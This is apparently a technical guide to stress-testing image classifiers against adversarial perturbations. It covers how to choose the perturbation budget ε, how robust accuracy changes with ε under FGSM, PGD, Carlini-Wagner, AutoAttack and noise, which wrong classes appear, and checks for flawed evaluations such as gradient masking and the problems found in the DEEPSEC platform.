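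They kept 8/255 for PathMNIST, a set of colour tissue images, although they say the classes are closer together in both medical datasets than in CIFAR-10. A specialist's judgement would be useful here, because a faint texture that looks like noise to most people may be what a pathologist uses to identify the tissue. An attack that removes that texture changes the evidence for the label.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) deals with uncertainty about the right ε by running its main experiments at 4/255, then repeating them with models trained at 8/255. The robust models' test accuracy fell slightly at the larger budget, but the overall trends stayed the same. The paper's conclusions therefore don't depend on which of these two budgets is used, though this doesn't show which ε is right.

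There is no standard perturbation budget for CLIP and similar models. Huang and colleagues tested CLIP encoders, among others, at 0.375/255. Work on making CLIP robust through further training commonly uses 1/255, 2/255 or 4/255. Attacks on complete vision-language systems often use larger budgets. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* uses up to 16/255, about 43 times the budget Huang and colleagues used.

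Much of this range comes from differences in the task. Huang and colleagues wanted to compare encoders that had no special protection, and their attacks used the encoders' gradients. In the attacks on complete systems, the attacker has no access to the target's gradients, so the perturbations have to work on a model the attacker cannot inspect. A score in one setting therefore does not predict the score in the other.

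### Official standards

Three official documents that testers might consult do not prescribe an ε:

- The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, defines and classifies attacks. It does not set a perturbation size for testing image classifiers.
- ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, describes ways to assess a network over a stated range of inputs. The user has to define that range for the application.
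- Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness. It also calls for measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, but specifies neither a norm nor a number.

A developer therefore cannot justify 8/255 by citing any of these documents. The developer has to explain in the technical record why the chosen perturbations are relevant to the system and its users.

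### A procedure for choosing ε

1. **Write down the purpose.** Comparing a model with published results, testing a security risk and ranking a set of encoders can each require a different ε.
2. **Choose the norm and include the reference budget if there is one.** This keeps the results comparable. State the pixel scale and picture size with it.
3. **Describe the attacker, if there is one.** Record what that person can change, whether anyone will see the picture, and whether it has to survive printing, compression or rounding. If small changes to pixel values are not the main threat, add tests of the changes that are.
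4. **Find the largest ε that preserves the label.** Attack a sample of pictures at several budgets, using the most robust model in the test as well as an ordinary one. Mix in clean pictures and ask people who know the subject to label them all. If they label 95% of clean pictures correctly, 94% at 4/255 and 80% at 8/255, the limit is probably near 4/255.
5. **Check the limit against the data.** Look separately at low-contrast pictures. Reject any ℓ∞ budget that exceeds half the smallest distance between classes, once duplicates and labelling errors are out of the dataset, or that can turn many of the pictures uniformly grey.
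6. **Run a small trial on separate pictures.** If all the models score close to 0% or 100%, add smaller or larger budgets. Keep any budget above the label-preserving limit out of the main accuracy figures.
7. **Fix the list before the final test and give a reason for each value.** A list for a greyscale medical dataset might contain 1/255 for file precision, 3/255 as the largest value at which specialists still agreed with the labels, and 8/255 only for comparison with earlier papers.

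## How the size of the perturbation changes the errors observed

Testers can plot robust accuracy against ε as a robustness-perturbation curve. The curve starts at clean accuracy and falls towards zero as ε grows. Its shape depends on both the model and the attack, and a weak attack can make the curve look much too flat.

### Building the curve

Let dᵢ be the distance from test picture i to the nearest error, with dᵢ = 0 if the model already misclassifies the picture. For N test pictures, the curve is

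ρ(ε) = (number of pictures with dᵢ > ε) / N.

A minimum-norm attack estimates every dᵢ, so one run gives the whole curve. Suppose it finds these ℓ∞ distances, in grey levels, for ten pictures and two models:

- Model A: 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 2.6
- Model B: 0, 0, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 20

Counting the distances above each ε gives the robust accuracies:

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
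|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 10% |

Model A is more accurate than B on clean pictures but less accurate at every other ε in the table, so their accuracy curves cross. Each curve passes 50% at the model's median distance, which is 0.55 grey levels for A and 8 for B. The area under each curve equals the mean distance, which is 0.8 grey levels for A and 8 for B, because each picture adds a tenth to the curve's height until ε reaches that picture's distance.

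PGD needs a separate run for each ε. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, used a binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack finds an error on each picture. For example, if the attack finds an error at 8/255, the next test is at 4/255, and otherwise it is at 12/255. Five tests between 0 and 16/255 narrow this smallest ε to a range half a grey level wide.

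A perturbation that causes an error at ε = 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true accuracy under attack never rises as ε grows. Measured accuracy can still rise, because the run at 8/255 may miss an error that the run at 4/255 found. This can be corrected by counting a picture as an error at every ε above the smallest one at which any run succeeded. PGD's steps must also add up to at least ε. Ten steps of 1/255 from the original picture can't change any pixel by more than 10/255, so measured accuracy would be flat beyond that ε for any model.

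### Ordinary models fail at less than one grey level

Dong and colleagues measured eight CIFAR-10 models with the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. These are four of them:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Median ℓ∞ distance, in grey levels | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 0.5 | 0.0% |
| Certified defence, trained for 2/255 | 66.3% | 4.1 | 34.3% |
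| Adversarial training with PGD at 8/255 | 87.3% | 7.7 | 48.3% |
| TRADES, trained at 8/255 | 84.9% | 9.4 | 56.8% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty for changing the prediction under attack to the ordinary loss on clean pictures.

A perturbation of half a grey level (ε = 0.5/255) makes the ordinary model misclassify half the pictures. A test that starts at ε = 8/255 would show only 0% accuracy, so testers need values below 1/255 to see how an ordinary model's accuracy falls as ε increases.

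Ordinary models also fail at small perturbations on other datasets. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced their accuracy to 0.04% or less on five medical datasets.

### What happens beyond the training ε

Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained models at many values of ε. Accuracy at values smaller than the one used in training was at least as high as at the training value. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just above the training value of 0.3.

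The steeper the accuracy curve is at a given ε, the more pictures have their nearest error at about that distance. The model appears to threshold pixel values, which would explain the sharp drop just above 0.3, because a change slightly larger than 0.3 passes the threshold at every pixel at once. High accuracy at 0.3 therefore doesn't imply high accuracy at 0.35.

The same MNIST model also seemed to resist ℓ2 perturbations, and Mądry and colleagues call its accuracy quite good even at ε = 4.5. Brendel and colleagues later found errors within an ℓ2 distance of 1.15 for half the pictures. The measured accuracy was therefore far too high, because PGD had missed most of the errors that its budget allowed.

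A model that is robust at one ε should also be robust at every smaller ε, because the larger set of perturbations contains the smaller one. But Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a fixed ε became robust only at that value. To address this, they drew a new ε between 0 and 16/255 for each training image, with small values more likely. A model that does well at 8/255 and badly at 2/255 has learned to defeat a particular attack, as the collapsed models of Teymourian and colleagues did.

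The ranking of two robust models can also reverse when ε exceeds the value used in training. Dong and colleagues compared two models trained at ε = 8/255, one with TRADES and one with PGD training. The TRADES model was more accurate at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). An attack at 38/255 may well change what a picture shows, so the second comparison matters less for most uses.

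### Why FGSM's error rate barely changes with ε

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues report an FGSM error rate of about 63% to 69% for every ε from 2/255 to 32/255. A sixteenfold increase in ε changed the result by only a few percentage points. Their accuracies for ordinary Inception v3 models show how much this depends on the attack:

| Attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
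| FGSM (model from earlier in training) | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated steps away from the correct class | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

FGSM computes the gradient only once, so apart from clipping, its perturbation at ε = 16/255 is eight times its perturbation at ε = 2/255. A larger ε moves the image farther in the same direction, whereas PGD can use the larger limit to search in new directions.

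Moving farther along the line may even undo an error. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 − 2ε + 0.2ε² logits, with ε in grey levels. The lead is negative only between about 1.8 and 8.2, so FGSM causes an error at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 but not at 16/255. *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020) reports pictures that a model misclassifies at one ε and classifies correctly at a larger one. In the table, accuracy under the one-step attack towards the least likely class rises from 27.2% to 29.5% between 8/255 and 16/255.

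Mądry and colleagues add evidence that the gradient at the original picture becomes a poor guide to larger perturbations. As they raised the size limit, the perturbations that PGD found correlated less and less with this gradient, and some pointed partly against it.

The third row of the table shows that repeated steps do not guarantee a good curve. A perturbation towards the least likely class is also a valid untargeted perturbation, so the fourth row proves that errors within 16/255 exist for at least 99.3% of pictures. The untargeted search found no error for about a quarter of these pictures. One possible cause is that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes when the model is very confident.

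The repeated attacks also took more steps as ε grew, from two or three at 2/255 to 20 at 16/255. Part of the fall in the fourth row may therefore come from the extra steps, and the 23.3% at 2/255 is probably too high.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested perturbations of up to 128/255. Accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly level until 32/255, then slowly fell to almost zero. They attribute the fall to the perturbation destroying the picture's content, so that even people can't recognise it. The level part of the curve reflects FGSM's weak search for errors. Like the later fall, it doesn't measure the distance to the nearest error.

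A flat FGSM curve can hide large differences between models. Dong and colleagues tested an ensemble whose training encourages its member networks to make different predictions. At 8/255, the ensemble and the PGD-trained model both had 56.0% accuracy under FGSM. Under the basic iterative method, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 12.2%, while the PGD-trained model's fell only to 48.3%.

Increasing ε helps an attack transfer to a different model. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8/255 to 16/255, errors increased by less than 1% on the network used to compute the perturbations, but errors that carried over to a second network increased by over 20%. Accuracy under transferred perturbations can therefore keep falling at values of ε where accuracy under the direct attack has already levelled off.

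### How far the correct class falls

Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. Together with ordinary accuracy, it shows how many errors are near misses. At 2/255, for example, repeated steps towards the least likely class left 23.3% ordinary accuracy and 49.3% top-5 accuracy. The correct class was therefore still in the top five for (49.3 − 23.3) / (100 − 23.3), or 34%, of the errors. The same calculation for the other results of Kurakin and colleagues gives:

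| Attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 72% | 42% | 39% | 38% | 39% |
| Repeated steps away from the correct class | 73% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 4% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 73% | 34% | 14% | 6% | 4% |

When an attack takes repeated steps, a larger ε pushes the correct class much farther down the classifier's ranking, even when it adds few new errors. The untargeted attack in the second row caused errors on 69% of pictures at ε = 2/255 and 74% at 16/255, but the share of near misses fell from 17% to 4%. Errors from one-step attacks hardly changed.

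These figures describe the correct class, not the wrong one that replaces it. ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so the correct breed can drop out of the top five predictions even when all five are dogs.

### Which wrong classes appear

Untargeted attacks tend to make a model mistake an image's class for a similar one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (Hou, Han and Li, 2022) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 model under a 20-step PGD attack labelled more than 40% of the dogs as cats. If the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, at most about 11% of the dogs would have been labelled as cats.

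They explain this with the gradient of cross-entropy, which weights each wrong class by its probability. Suppose a picture of a dog gets 90% for dog, 8% for cat and 2% for the other eight classes together. Cat then has 80% of the weight on the wrong classes, so the first step moves the picture mainly towards cat. This raises the probability of cat, which gives cat even more weight in the next step. An untargeted attack therefore often behaves like a targeted attack aimed at the most similar class.

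MNIST shows a similar pattern. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020), 53.5% of the misclassified 4s were classified as 9s. The attack can turn a 4 into a 9 while reusing most of its strokes.

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examined 289,244 adversarial examples made with PGD or Carlini-Wagner, counting only those that also fooled a model other than the one used to make them. In about 71% of cases, the wrong label was already among the model's top five predictions for the original picture.

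| Group | Classes in the group | Errors that stay in the group | Expected if wrong classes were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Reptiles | 36 | 62.8% | 3.5% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

The pattern held for both attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether confusing two brown dog breeds should count as a successful attack. It should if the model has to tell breeds apart, but if a system only needs to detect dogs, the usual error rate greatly exaggerates the problem. In that case, a tester can merge the breeds into one class before counting errors.

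#### Robust models and different architectures

Adversarial training seems to strengthen the grouping. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) attacked CIFAR-10 models with 20-step PGD at 8/255. It was much easier to change the robust model's prediction from one animal to another than from an animal to a vehicle. This makes sense if the robust model relies on features that people also recognise, since a dog shares more of these with a cat than with a truck.

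The network's design also affects which errors appear. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) compared a standard wide residual network with networks designed by evolutionary search. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the standard network's errors were spread across the other classes, while the errors of DENSER, an evolved network, were concentrated in a few.

#### The effect of ε on the wrong class

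At a small ε, an attack can reach only the nearest classes. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that the mean ℓ2 perturbation needed was 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong class and 0.33 to reach a random one. For a typical image, an ε between these two values allows the easiest error but not most of the others. A larger ε makes more wrong classes reachable, but an untargeted attack may still end at the nearest one.

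The attack's target can affect the kind of error more than ε does. Kurakin and colleagues describe untargeted attacks that make a classifier confuse two breeds of sled dog. To get more serious mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an airplane, they targeted the least likely class. A tester who wants to know whether such a mistake is possible within ε has to target it directly.

There is little evidence on how the mix of wrong classes changes with ε. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* used 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and Ozbulak and colleagues used 38/255 for PGD on ImageNet. The two studies also differ in their models, classes and attacks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of ε.

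### Confidence in the wrong answer

In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues' panda, the network classified the original picture as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the perturbed one as "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*. A network can therefore assign a wrong label with far more confidence than the correct label it replaces.

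PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the classifier's confidence in its errors tends to grow with ε. If two classes hold nearly all the probability, a lead of k logits gives the leading class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵏ). Suppose the nearest error is 2 grey levels away and the wrong class gains one logit on the correct class for each further grey level. PGD then gives the wrong class a probability of 50% at ε = 2/255, 73% at 3/255 and 99.3% at 7/255.

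Carlini-Wagner errors at κ = 0 have low confidence by design, however robust the model is. With two classes, raising κ to 5 would give the wrong class about 99.3% confidence.

Confidence also depends on the scale of the logits, so comparing it across values of ε on one model is safer than comparing it between models. Measurements of confidence are much rarer than measurements of accuracy, and the panda example covers only one image at one ε.

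### Which true classes fail first

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. For example, a CIFAR-10 model with 50% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 could classify 80% of pictures correctly in each of the four vehicle classes and 30% in each of the six animal classes (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50). Classes that resemble another class, such as cats and dogs, should tend to fail at a smaller ε because their pictures lie closer to a decision boundary.

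The available results only partly support the idea that vehicles are harder to attack than animals. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* found that cars and trucks were the hardest classes to attack in one of its ℓ2 tests, but airplanes were easier. Which classes are hardest probably depends on the model and the norm.

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) measured errors on one class from each dataset, the digit 9 in MNIST and dogs in CIFAR-10, at several values of ε. Training that gave these classes extra protection helped more as ε increased. This shows that a class's disadvantage can depend on ε, but two classes are too few to establish which ones usually fail first. Anyone who has saved minimum-norm distances can plot each class's error rate against ε without running another attack.

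### How errors from noise grow with σ

For a single picture, an ideal attack succeeds at every ε above the distance to the nearest error and fails at every ε below it. Noise has no such threshold. With a flat decision boundary at distance d and no clipping, the error rate is Φ(−d/σ). For d = 0.5, it rises as follows:

| σ | Error rate for this picture |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
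| 0.4 | 11% |
| 1.0 | 31% |

In this two-class case, the error rate under Gaussian noise stays below 50% however large σ becomes, because half of all random directions lead away from the boundary. An ideal ℓ2 attack on the same image always succeeds once ε exceeds 0.5.

A picture from *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) shows that chance affects whether a random perturbation causes an error. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.94 made a network misclassify a cat. Of two random perturbations ten times as long, one caused an error and the other did not.

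Across the four perturbations, increasing the size has different effects:

| Perturbation | Number of errors | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | rises quickly, then may stay flat or even fall | many near misses, with little change as ε grows |
| PGD | keeps rising if the search is thorough | often a similar class, with the correct class falling farther behind |
| Carlini-Wagner | the attack returns the size, from which the tester calculates the curve | barely past the boundary at κ = 0, more confident at higher κ |
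| Gaussian noise | rises gradually with σ | little direct evidence on wrong classes or confidence |

Errors from noise need not have the same labels as errors from attacks, as in Ford and colleagues' "miniature poodle" example.

### How much rankings change with ε

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published the most extensive study of whole curves among those discussed here. They tested 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures for each model and norm. For each picture, they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack in an ensemble found.

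The ensembles were chosen by repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack improved the result most per query. Seventeen models were used to choose them, and the other 13 to test whether the choice worked on new models. With 12,000 queries per image, the ensembles' curves were at least as close to the best known curve as AutoAttack's on all 13 test models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞.

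The ensembles' advantage over AutoAttack was smaller at the reference budget alone. Under ℓ2, they matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, and robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average than with AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞, they matched or beat it on only 5 of 13 models, and robust accuracy was 0.2 points lower on average with AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore remains a sound choice for testing at a single ℓ∞ budget.

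Scionis and colleagues then ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten values of ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two places.

In the study, for example, the CIFAR-10 models C9 and C19 swap ranks when the perturbation exceeds the reference budget, and so do the ImageNet models I1 and I3.

| Norm and reference budget | Leader at the reference budget | Model that overtakes it at larger ε |
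|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5 | C19, 70.3% | C9, 58.9% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | I3, 54.1% | I1, 45.3% |

The leads were 11.4 and 8.8 points, too large for a few images to reverse. C19 was trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, while C9 was trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together, which may explain why C9's ℓ2 accuracy fell more slowly.

The counts of rank changes need more caution. Many models have similar scores, and the top three under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 are within 1.2 points at 8/255, or 12 of the 1,000 images. Models can also change rank at very small ε because their clean accuracy differs, or at very large ε, where few images are still classified correctly. Under ℓ∞, the pair in the table is the only one the study observed reversing order solely above the reference budget, so much of the reordering probably occurs at smaller ε.

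#### An index over the whole curve

To rank models without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index:

index = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier.

The frontier describes an imaginary model that matches the best tested model on each picture. Suppose two models have these distances, in grey levels:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Mean | Index |
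|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 67% |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 7 | 78% |
| Frontier | 2 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 9 | 100% |

The area under a curve is the mean distance, so the index is the model's mean distance divided by the frontier's. All models on the same dataset and norm share a frontier, so ranking them by the index gives the same order as ranking them by mean distance. A new model can raise the frontier, which lowers every other model's score but doesn't change their order.

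In the same example, model B has a higher index than model A, even though at 5/255 A classifies three of the four pictures correctly and B only one. B's index is higher because one of its pictures has a distance of 20. The index counts every ε equally, up to the largest distance found for any model, so it includes values at which the picture may no longer fit its label. Using the index avoids having to choose one ε, but it includes many values that may not matter for a particular application.

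C9 has a slightly higher ℓ2 index than C19 (60.4% against 59.5%), although it is 11.4 points behind at the reference budget. Under ℓ∞, I3's index is only slightly higher than I1's (75.0% against 74.1%). A tester who cares about perturbations near the reference budget would choose C19 and I3, which both lead by a clear margin there.

The choice of norm changes the ranking even more. These are the places of five CIFAR-10 models among the 20, by index:

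| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

An index over all values of ε thus still leaves the tester to decide which norm matters.

The order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries in six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm. But all the attacks in the ensembles use gradients, so a model with masked gradients could get a high index without being robust. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding attacks that work without gradients. They also note that choosing the ensembles requires first running every attack on the reference models, which the query limit doesn't include.

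### A conclusion that survived a change of ε

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* tested whether medical classifiers learn patterns that predict the label but that small perturbations can reverse. To isolate these patterns, the researchers used 100-step PGD to push each training image towards a random wrong class, then labelled it as that class. The new dataset would look mislabelled to a specialist, so a model trained on it can do well on ordinary test images only by using the patterns that PGD changed.

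Models trained on relabelled images were compared with ordinary and adversarially trained models on five datasets. At a perturbation size of 4/255, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) on the PathMNIST tissue images was 88.55% for the ordinary model, 76.08% for the adversarially trained model and 59.24% for the model trained on relabelled images. Random guessing would give about 11%.

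With perturbations of 8/255 instead of 4/255, the models trained on relabelled pictures gained a little accuracy on some datasets and lost more on others, but still scored well above chance. The main conclusions probably held because they rested on large differences, such as 59% against 11%. A ranking of models only one point apart could change more easily.

The experiment varied ε in training and in building the relabelled datasets, and measured accuracy on unperturbed pictures. AutoAttack results are available only at 4/255, where the adversarially trained models lost 18.6 points on PathMNIST but 5.8 on OrganSMNIST, a set of organ scans. So although the main conclusions were stable as ε changed, they don't show how these models' robust accuracies would compare at 8/255.

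## Running, checking and reporting a stress test

A thorough test runs noise and several attacks on the same pictures, then checks that the results are consistent with each other. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues, 2020) reports enough figures to follow such a test on CIFAR-10. Its method trains a ResNet-18 without adversarial examples and penalises differences between the network's logits for a picture and for a coarse copy with 3 bits per colour value instead of 8.

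### One test from start to finish

The tester first writes down the question, such as how often someone with full access to the model can cause any wrong label by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. This question specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, which Carlini and colleagues call a threat model. An error at a larger ε or in another norm may be worth knowing about, but it does not answer this question.

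The next step is to measure clean accuracy with the same code that will run the attacks. For Addepalli and colleagues' model it was 82.4%. If a published model scores several points below its reported accuracy, the preprocessing is probably wrong. Running the attacks on an ordinary network can also reveal faults. In the same study, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 92.3% on clean pictures and 0.0% under seven-step PGD, so an attack that leaves such a model with 30% accuracy is faulty.

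The next test uses Gaussian noise with the same ℓ2 length as the attack. On CIFAR-10, an FGSM perturbation at 8/255 is about 1.74 long, so the matching noise has σ = 8/255. PGD perturbations are usually a little shorter, because some pixel values change by less than the limit. If their average length is 1.55 (an illustrative figure), the matching σ is 1.55/55.4 ≈ 0.028, or about 7/255. Addepalli and colleagues used uniform noise between −8/255 and 8/255, which is a weaker control because it is only about 1.0 long.

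After that, the tester runs FGSM, followed by PGD with more and more steps:

| Test at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No perturbation | 82.4% |
| Uniform noise (1,000 pictures, 100,000 draws each) | 79.8% |
| FGSM | 50.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 41.7% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 35.7% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 34.7% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 34.4% |

Noise lowers accuracy by about 3 points and FGSM lowers it by 32, although the FGSM perturbation is less than twice as long as the noise, so most of FGSM's damage comes from the direction of its perturbation. For iterative attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that this adds no errors. In this test, going from 50 steps to 1,000 added only about 24 errors in 10,000 pictures.

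More restarts can still change the result. Addepalli and colleagues also trained a variant that measures the difference between logits with the ℓ1 norm. It looked more robust than the main model under 20-step PGD (46.8% accuracy against 35.7%). But in tests on 1,000 pictures, its accuracy fell to 24.8% under 500 steps with 100 restarts, while the main model kept 34.9% under 50 steps with 1,000 restarts.

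A minimum-norm attack then estimates how far the errors are from the original images. Carlini-Wagner, with nine searches over c and up to 200 steps in each, found errors at a mean ℓ2 distance of 0.80 on the main model and 0.70 on a PGD-trained one. The models ranked in the opposite order under 1,000-step PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255, where the PGD-trained model was more accurate (47.0% against 34.4%). An ℓ∞ minimum-norm attack, such as FMN, is more likely than Carlini-Wagner to find additional errors that count in the ℓ∞ test.

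AutoAttack is a sensible final test, because PGD can miss errors even with many steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack for a CIFAR-10 model trained with a modified FGSM at 8/255.

Finally, the tester combines the attacks picture by picture, counting a picture as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose the model classifies pictures 1 to 5 of ten correctly under one attack and pictures 4 to 8 under another. Each attack alone gives 50% robust accuracy, but the model gets only pictures 4 and 5 right under both, so the combined figure is 20%. The same rule applies to restarts. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran 20-step PGD from three random starts and kept the worst result for each picture.

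### Checks on the attacks

Some results are impossible if the attacks work properly. Most of these checks come from Carlini and colleagues:

| Expected result | What a failure usually means | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Errors increase as ε grows | the search misses errors at larger ε | more steps, and a step size that grows with ε |
| An attack with no limit causes an error on every picture | the attack or its code is broken | start from a picture of another class |
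| PGD causes more errors than FGSM | a bad step size or a faulty projection | plot the loss after each step, then reduce the step size |
| White-box attacks cause more errors than transferred or gradient-free ones | gradient masking | another loss, and a close look at the pictures that only the other attack breaks |
| Noise breaks no picture that survives PGD | the gradient search is missing easy errors | more restarts and another loss |

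*Busting the Paper Ballot* gives an example of the first failure. APGD's success on one ballot classifier did not rise steadily as ε grew. Two other networks were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero, and a modified DLR loss avoided this problem.

The second check is the strictest. With ε = 1 on the [0, 1] scale, an attack can replace any picture with any other, so accuracy should be 0% unless the model gives every possible picture the same label. Even at ε = 0.5, an attack can turn every picture into the same grey image, so accuracy should be no better than guessing.

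A model can pass one check for masking and fail another. A network that Addepalli and colleagues trained on FGSM examples scored 96.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under 20-step PGD, so it passed the check that PGD should lower accuracy more than FGSM. But FGSM perturbations made on a different network, a VGG-19, lowered its accuracy to 78.7%, causing about seven times as many errors as those made with the model's own gradients. This is a clear sign of masking. The paper's main model passed this second check, with 78.9% accuracy under the transferred perturbations and 50.1% under its own.

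Passing this check is informative only if the comparison attack is strong enough. Addepalli and colleagues also used SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs along random directions, and measured 70.5% accuracy. This is far above the PGD result, as expected, but they ran SPSA for only five iterations. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks without gradients can need more than 100,000 queries. Stronger evidence comes from a test of the images that survived 50-step PGD with 100 restarts. Each was given 100,000 random perturbations, and none failed.

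A smooth loss curve doesn't show that a model is robust either. Durgule recorded the loss after every PGD step on models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The average curves looked similar for adversarially trained models whose robust accuracy differed substantially.

Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could pass every check on their list. They also note that some of the strongest defences they knew of, including that of Mądry and colleagues, did not satisfy every item.

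### Faults in the code

The checks cannot detect an ε set on the wrong pixel scale, because the attacks still work properly, but at a different ε. CIFAR-10's colour channels have standard deviations near 0.25, so an ε of 8/255 applied to normalised values changes the actual pixels by only about 2/255. The only way to find this error is to measure the finished perturbation.

Failing to clip the attacked pictures makes the model look less robust than it is. Their pixel values should all lie between 0 and 1.

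Rounding pixel values to whole grey levels can change PGD results as well as Carlini-Wagner ones, because PGD with a random start usually produces values between those levels. If the attacker has to submit an image file, the tester should save the attacked images in a lossless 8-bit format, reload them and recount the classifier's errors. If the original image is 8-bit and the ℓ∞ budget is a whole number of grey levels, rounding cannot push a pixel over the budget.

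Another easy mistake is to leave the network in training mode, where layers such as dropout make its output random. Running the same clean picture twice and comparing the logits reveals this.

#### Pictures the model already gets wrong

Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified picture. The choice changes the percentage a great deal. With 82.4% clean accuracy and 34.4% accuracy under attack, the same test gives:

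| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | correct under attack / all pictures | 34.4% |
| Survival rate | correct under attack / correct before it | 41.7% |
| Attack success rate | newly wrong / correct before it | 58.3% |
| Error rate under attack | wrong under attack / all pictures | 65.6% |

Noise tests have the same ambiguity. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for random perturbations, defines its measure with a formula that compares each prediction with the correct label, but its text describes the measure as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. If a model gives a picture the same wrong label with and without noise, the score is 0% by the formula and 100% by the description.

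### DEEPSEC

In 2019, Ling and colleagues published DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) examined DEEPSEC's versions of four attacks and one defence and found a significant flaw in each.

The published results contained several warning signs. On MNIST, an attacker succeeded less often at ε = 0.6 than at 0.2. FGSM at ε = 0.3 succeeded 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. PGD reached 82.4%, although earlier work had reported 100%.

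The budgets were also too large. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC used 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual 8/255. Some tests went up to 0.6, which is more than an attack needs to turn every picture a uniform grey.

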